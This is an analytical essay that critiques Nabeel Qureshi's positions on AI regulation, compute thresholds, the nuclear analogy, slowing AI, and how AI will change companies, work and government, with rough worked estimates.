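| Banning AI deployment | Against | Unconstitutional, and the costs exceed the benefits |
| Monitoring all computing chips | Against | Could violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches |
| Licences for open-source models | Against | Might violate the First Amendment, which protects speech; restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies |
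| Mandatory evaluations | Against "this early" | Better models appear every few months, and researchers are still learning what to measure |
| Disclosure of large training runs | For | AI might begin to improve itself rapidly |
| Identity checks on customers of large data centres | For | The same |
| Grants for outside evaluators | For | AI companies mostly led the testing of their own models |
| Plans for societal resilience | For | Some misuse will always happen |

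Qureshi's constitutional objections are weakly supported. He states as fact that such rules violate the Constitution, but he hedges his supporting arguments with "could" and "might" and cites no court decision.

Disclosure has a practical problem that his own figures reveal. An executive order then in force, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made companies report any training run above 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Qureshi believed, then a model that needed 10^26 operations in July 2024 would need far fewer 29 months later, in December 2026:

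10^26 / 2^(29/8) ≈ 8 × 10^24

It would fall far below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover many harmless models. It could instead base the rule on what a model can do, which would require evaluations.

This makes his opposition to mandatory evaluations harder to defend. He feared that a law would lock in bad tests, but a law can require outside testing and let the evaluators choose the tests. He also says that a published test soon ends up in training data, so the most effective tests have to be secret. Companies have an incentive to avoid secret tests, and he mentions that some had already complained that the British government's evaluations were slow and opaque. Such companies can stop cooperating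 if evaluations are voluntary.

### The nuclear comparison

Qureshi prefers to compare AI to nuclear energy, whereas people who worry about AI often compare it to nuclear bombs. By his account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped approving reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and did not resume until 2012. He says the United States lost decades of innovation while the risk of nuclear war remained.

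This history leaves out a lot. After the accident, the commission licensed dozens of reactors that were already under construction, and no utility applied to build a new one for almost three decades. Utilities had started cancelling orders before 1979, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. Regulation added to the cost of reactors, but it wasn't the only reason for the gap.

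The comparison also leaves out that governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium and inspecting the plants that make them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Similar controls on AI would require an ingredient that is scarce and hard to hide, and the obvious candidate is advanced chips.

### Would restraint be futile?

Qureshi wrote that attempts to curb AI would be "futile". He argued that chips would keep getting faster and open-source models would keep improving, so China and any capable university department with a computing cluster would still be able to build AGI. He also wrote that a slowdown in the United States would leave the country less prepared for a world where its rivals had AGI.

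His description of the chip industry, however, suggests that slowing AI down may be feasible. He says Nvidia had 80% of the market for AI chip design and software, TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chip production depends on. It is hard to think of another industry that governments could slow by putting pressure on so few companies, though the governments concerned would have to agree to do it.

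His growth rates also allow a rough estimate of what restraint could achieve. They imply that effective compute grows about 6.8 times a year. Suppose governments had frozen spending on training in July 2024, while chips kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by 2.8. Effective compute would then grow about 4 times a year. The level that his trend reaches at the end of 2029, after 5.5 years, would take longer:

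5.5 × ln(6.8) / ln(4) ≈ 7.6 years

If budgets were frozen, AGI would arrive in early 2032, a delay of about two years. The delay would be longer if the freeze also slowed the search for better methods, and much shorter if one large country refused to take part. Two more years would not prevent AGI, but people working on safeguards might find them very useful.

Qureshi also argues that regulation could stifle American innovation. He can hold both views only if the rules bind Americans and no one else, so much depends on whether countries could reach an agreement. He gives this little attention, and the one agreement he imagines concerns AI weapons. Countries would show that a model was not harmful in particular ways by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The idea is appealing, but someone would first have to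 define "harmful" precisely enough for a mathematical proof.

### Being in the room

By October 2024 he had extended his argument for working in grey areas to AI. In *Reflections on Palantir* he wrote that AI probably isn't wholly good or evil, and that neither staying away from it nor calling for a pause, "which is a fantasy", was likely to be the best response. He thought anyone who could plausibly work on AI issues should probably do so. He considered evaluations, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and societal resilience the easy cases, but also encouraged people to work on harder ones, such as government AI policy and the use of AI in healthcare.

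He supports this by observing that almost all of the most influential people in AI are "in the room", which for him means an AI lab, a government or an influential think tank. He defines the phrase so broadly that the observation is nearly true by definition. It also doesn't show that joining made these people influential, since labs and governments tend to recruit people who already are. In a footnote, he gives Paul Christiano, who had gone into government, as his model of someone who made the right choice. Three months earlier, Qureshi had used Christiano's scenario as his example of arguments too speculative to guide policy.

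The essay also praises Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for describing AI's benefits well. Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his two reasons was the speed of progress since about that summer. He shares Qureshi's fear that holding back altogether would put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, but he thinks building it too fast is reckless.

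White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. A company gives up little by backing the call until it delays a model. Even so, Qureshi had treated slowing down as a demand from outsiders, and now people running the leading labs supported it.

Qureshi could fairly reply that he had called only a pause a fantasy, and Amodei opposes a general pause too. They disagree more about what governments should require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. The November essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before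 a much stronger model helps build the next one. In 2024 Qureshi thought it too early for the law to require any evaluations, and he never said what evidence would justify requiring them.

Amodei's call is good evidence that insiders are listened to, but it also shows a difficulty with relying on them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. He also rejects the idea that any AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

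Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, went further in his October 2026 piece, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Qureshi could accept much of its argument, since the room he has in mind includes governments and think tanks, and he allowed that people might "later have to leave and sound the alarm". Bengio himself has had considerable influence on AI policy without working at a frontier lab. They would have to settle how much a lab changes when its worried employees leave. If the lab can replace them easily, their departure may only make it somewhat less cautious, but it would have to work harder to keep them if their skills are scarce or their presence reassures regulators and recruits.

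## How does he think AI will change work, companies and government?

Qureshi expects AI to change large organisations a great deal, though more slowly than the models improve. An AI agent can do a company's work only if it can read and change the company's records, and in his experience large companies rarely keep their records in a state that allows this. So he thinks companies have to integrate their data first, and that those that already have will benefit from AI before the rest.

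### Getting at the data

An aircraft maker might want an AI agent to reschedule work whenever a part arrives late. The agent would have to find out which aircraft needs the part, where that aircraft is in the factory and which jobs depend on the part. At Airbus, that information was in SAP, a widely used business system, in tables whose names Qureshi compares to an alien language. An agent that could only read the records would still need someone else to change the schedule.

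According to *Reflections on Palantir*, data integration starts with negotiation, because somebody controls each data source. Engineers then clean the data, which often arrives as PDFs or many Excel files, and put it where everyone can access it.

Palantir also built what it calls an ontology, a map from obscure tables to things people recognise, such as a part, a work order or an aircraft. Qureshi explained in a podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky, *Nabeel S. Qureshi* (2025), that this piece of Foundry came out of the Airbus project. The Airbus application was too specific to sell elsewhere, but Palantir could sell the idea behind it to other customers. The same map should help an LLM look up aircraft 79 without guessing which table holds it.

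Getting access to data is often the hardest step. Security staff have to prevent leaks, and locking everything down is the easiest way to do it. Other gatekeepers are protecting their jobs. Qureshi describes an employee who is the only person who understands how the company calculates its sales. Colleagues wait weeks for answers, and that dependence makes the job very secure. Software that lets everyone look up the figures themselves threatens that security. Some customers bought pilots of 8 to 12 weeks, and Palantir's engineers spent almost all of that time getting access, then rushed in the last week to produce something to show.

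Palantir dealt with the security worry by letting customers restrict access down to single rows of a table and by logging who had looked at what. These controls don't persuade an employee who guards the sales figures to share them. Agents give security staff a new reason for caution because they can mistakenly change the payroll, which does more damage than answering a question about it incorrectly.

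### What a better model can't speed up

Qureshi estimates that analysis is only the last 5 or 10% of the work on a data project. A model that did the analysis instantly, and nothing else, would save 5 or 10% of the time. Coding agents can now help with the cleaning and joining too, which leaves the wait for permission. He says that this commonly took six to eight weeks. If a project lasts 12 weeks and AI cuts everything except the wait to nothing, the speed-up is between:

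12 / 8 = 1.5 and 12 / 6 = 2

No improvement in the model can raise it above two. This is a good reason to expect companies to lag well behind the technology. But the inputs are one man's recollections, and companies that hired Palantir probably had messier data than most.

Individuals don't have this problem. Qureshi told Rachitsky that he had recently written a quick script to sort transactions for his taxes. The records were his own, so he didn't need anyone's permission.

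### Who gains

He expects the biggest productivity gains in manufacturing, defence, logistics and healthcare, where Palantir has spent years connecting data. In the interview he said that data nobody else has becomes more valuable once everyone can use the same models, and that this was why Palantir was probably going to "100X again". Rachitsky had put its value at about $200 billion, so a hundredfold rise would make it worth $20 trillion, around two-thirds of US GDP in 2024. That is hard to take literally, and Qureshi had disclosed the year before that he owned the stock.

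His argument also has a gap, because if AI makes cleaning and joining data cheaper, others can more easily catch up with the years of work Palantir put into it. Qureshi says Palantir's biggest competitor is the customer who decides to build its own system, and coding agents help that customer too. But a rival can't use a coding agent to get the permission Palantir already has. ICE's repeated purchases, which it justified partly by its existing use of Palantir's software, suggest that this advantage is real.

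He is less hopeful about the effect on the public. He told Rachitsky that he sometimes has the "horrifying thought" that AGI will arrive within two years and healthcare will still be broken. He explains that hospitals want to free up beds for much the same reason that restaurants want to turn over tables. An agent with perfect access to a hospital's data would presumably work on freeing up beds, whether or not patients needed that most. His own medical and health startup had six people at the time.

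### Engineers on site, at a lower price

AI companies have taken up Palantir's practice of sending engineers to customers. Qureshi said in 2025 that the labs were building such teams, but he expected the teams to adapt the labs' own products to a customer's problem, and couldn't see Anthropic building something entirely from scratch. The blogger Vivek Haldar has since written that the major model vendors are "aggressively hiring" these forward deployed engineers. By his account, the vendors' engineers don't have to pay for themselves because they get customers to use more of the vendor's models, while a startup has to fund its engineers some other way.

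Palantir judged itself partly by revenue per engineer, so it had a reason to turn each custom job into a product that needed fewer people next time. A company that sells model use by the token has less need to economise on engineers. Haldar also doubts that the labs can win over corporate buyers with good models alone, which is close to Qureshi's point about gatekeepers.

Qureshi thinks AI has made the practice affordable for smaller customers. He told Rachitsky that the cost of such work had fallen at least five- to tenfold, and described startups that charge $250,000 where Palantir might charge $5 million, with one engineer looking after five customers. Lenny's Newsletter adds that less technical employees can now deliver work that used to require senior engineers.

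His numbers are roughly consistent. A Palantir team of four or five on a $5 million contract brings in $1 million to $1.25 million per engineer, and one engineer with five customers at $250,000 each also brings in $1.25 million. Labour per customer has fallen from four or five engineers to a fifth of one, a factor of 20 to 25. That is more than his estimate of the fall in cost, so the cheaper projects must also be simpler or reuse more existing software. The industry would need 20 to 25 times as many customers to employ the same number of engineers.

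### Leverage or replacement

Qureshi is optimistic about work in general. In *Dialectic 50*, Dahl summarises a podcast conversation with Qureshi and Tyler Cowen in which Qureshi treated AI as something that gives people leverage, while most people imagine it replacing them. If machines can produce the output, people who make a good deal can achieve much more than before. Deciding whom to trust and what to build therefore becomes more valuable.

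This is sound economics as far as it goes, since when one ingredient becomes cheaper, whatever is used with it tends to gain value. But it describes a founder's prospects much better than those of someone who sells finished work, such as a freelance animator, who doesn't choose the deal. A founder who can do more with one partner may therefore hire fewer animators.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much of that kind of work AI can do. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find an AI agent's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the paper came out, but newer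 models do far better.

Even a high score wouldn't show that an agent can do the same work inside a large company. Each project in the index comes with a clear brief and all the necessary files, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with a client or a team. So the agents start at the point Palantir's engineers reached only after two months of negotiation.

Data from inside a firm provide a better test. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Workers with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained 34%, and the most experienced workers gained very little. The assistant's developer had trained it on the company's past chats, with information about which workers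 handled them best.

That fits Qureshi's belief in proprietary data, and the data was unusually easy to use because support chats are already stored as text in one system. However, the assistant only gave advice and didn't need to change any records, so firms can evidently get a decent gain before they solve the whole problem he describes. The study predates ChatGPT, and none of its workers handed a task to an agent.

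### Slop and care

Qureshi worries partly about the quality of work that AI makes cheap to produce. In a conversation listed under 31 March in Metacast's *Nabeel S. Qureshi* (2025), he discussed the spread of "slop" through media and culture, with "care" as its opposite. According to Your Daily Eko's *Slop vs. care*, he defines slop as efficient, mass-produced, careless and cut off from tradition, while care takes close attention and a human presence in the making. He also describes creativity as generation followed by selection.

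AI has made generating very easy, so on this account people would contribute mostly by selecting, which is close to what he later told Dahl about deals. The account is useful for thinking about a writer who asks a model for twenty openings and keeps one. The definition of care is more of a problem. If care requires a human presence, no machine can make anything with care, however good the result, and the claim that AI produces slop becomes partly a matter of definition. The definition also leaves open whether customers will pay more for care when they can't see it in the product.

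### Government

*Compounding Intelligence* recommends that government use AI in back-office work, build technical expertise inside agencies and publish more datasets. Qureshi also wants public investment in data and computing power for universities and open-source developers. He expects agencies will need to partner with energy companies so that AI training doesn't strain the main electricity grid.

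Back-office work is a sensible place to start because an official can usually correct a misfiled form more easily than a wrongly refused benefit. The case for in-house expertise is stronger. In his Palantir essay, Qureshi complains about governments paying Deloitte $110 million for a website that doesn't work, and about San Francisco's school district spending $40 million on a payroll system that failed. An agency without its own engineers can't easily tell a good bid from a bad one. To his credit, this advice would also make agencies less dependent on companies like Palantir.

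His account of gatekeepers applies less well to government. In a company, a team that refuses to share sales figures is mostly a nuisance. But the US Privacy Act of 1974 limits when a federal agency may pass personal records to another, so an official who refuses to hand them over may be doing what Congress intended. Merging separate databases removes the protection citizens had because their records were hard to combine. Software can enforce limits on sharing row by row, as Palantir's does, but whoever runs the system can also relax them.

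### Competition

Qureshi predicted in 2024 that proprietary models would outpace open-source ones, because only the largest technology companies could afford the training and the private data. He allowed one exception, that a large company might release a powerful model's weights for anyone to run. Chinese companies have done roughly that. By late 2026 they made the best open models, which trailed the leading American models by some months.

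So he had the order right, but a lead of a few months is worth much less to a business than he implied. He noted that developers could rent one capable open model for 50 cents per million tokens, a hundredth of the price a year earlier. A company that can wait a few months for a cheaper model has little reason to depend on one supplier, which supports his later view that the advantage lies in data. The study mentions deals in which OpenAI paid publishers such as Axel Springer and the Associated Press for their data.

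### Can a company buy a conscience?

In *Rented Virtue*, Qureshi and Will Manidis discuss what might keep AI companies honest. They predict that the next ten years of AI will produce more businesses with too much money and no clear identity than any earlier boom. They expect these companies to buy virtue by funding an institute or publishing an anxious annual letter, without changing their real work. They compare ethics boards and AI safety teams to the museum boards that bankers joined in the 1980s.

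Manidis and Qureshi's counterexample is the Quaker merchants of eighteenth-century England, who made up about 1% of the population and built a remarkable share of the country's industry. A Quaker who cheated a customer faced expulsion from his community. Strangers knew this, so they could trade with Quakers across an ocean with hardly any contract. Manidis and Qureshi conclude that a rule that demands sacrifice survives only if people believe that it comes from outside themselves and that they can't renegotiate it, and that no secular substitute is enough.

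The history supports a narrower conclusion, because much of the effect came from expulsion, and any community that can shut out a cheat has some of the same power. A law, too, is an outside rule that a company can't renegotiate by itself. It can stop a company releasing an untested model without making anyone there more moral, yet in 2024 Qureshi opposed compulsory testing.

The comparison with museum boards is also hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to work on evaluations and alignment. He could say that safety teams are decorative only when they can't delay a product, but *Rented Virtue* doesn't draw that distinction. According to Dahl, he joked in the conversation with Cowen that if he were more religious he would camp outside the AI labs and get his brightest young people hired there. This is his old argument for being present where decisions are made, applied to missionaries instead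 of engineers.
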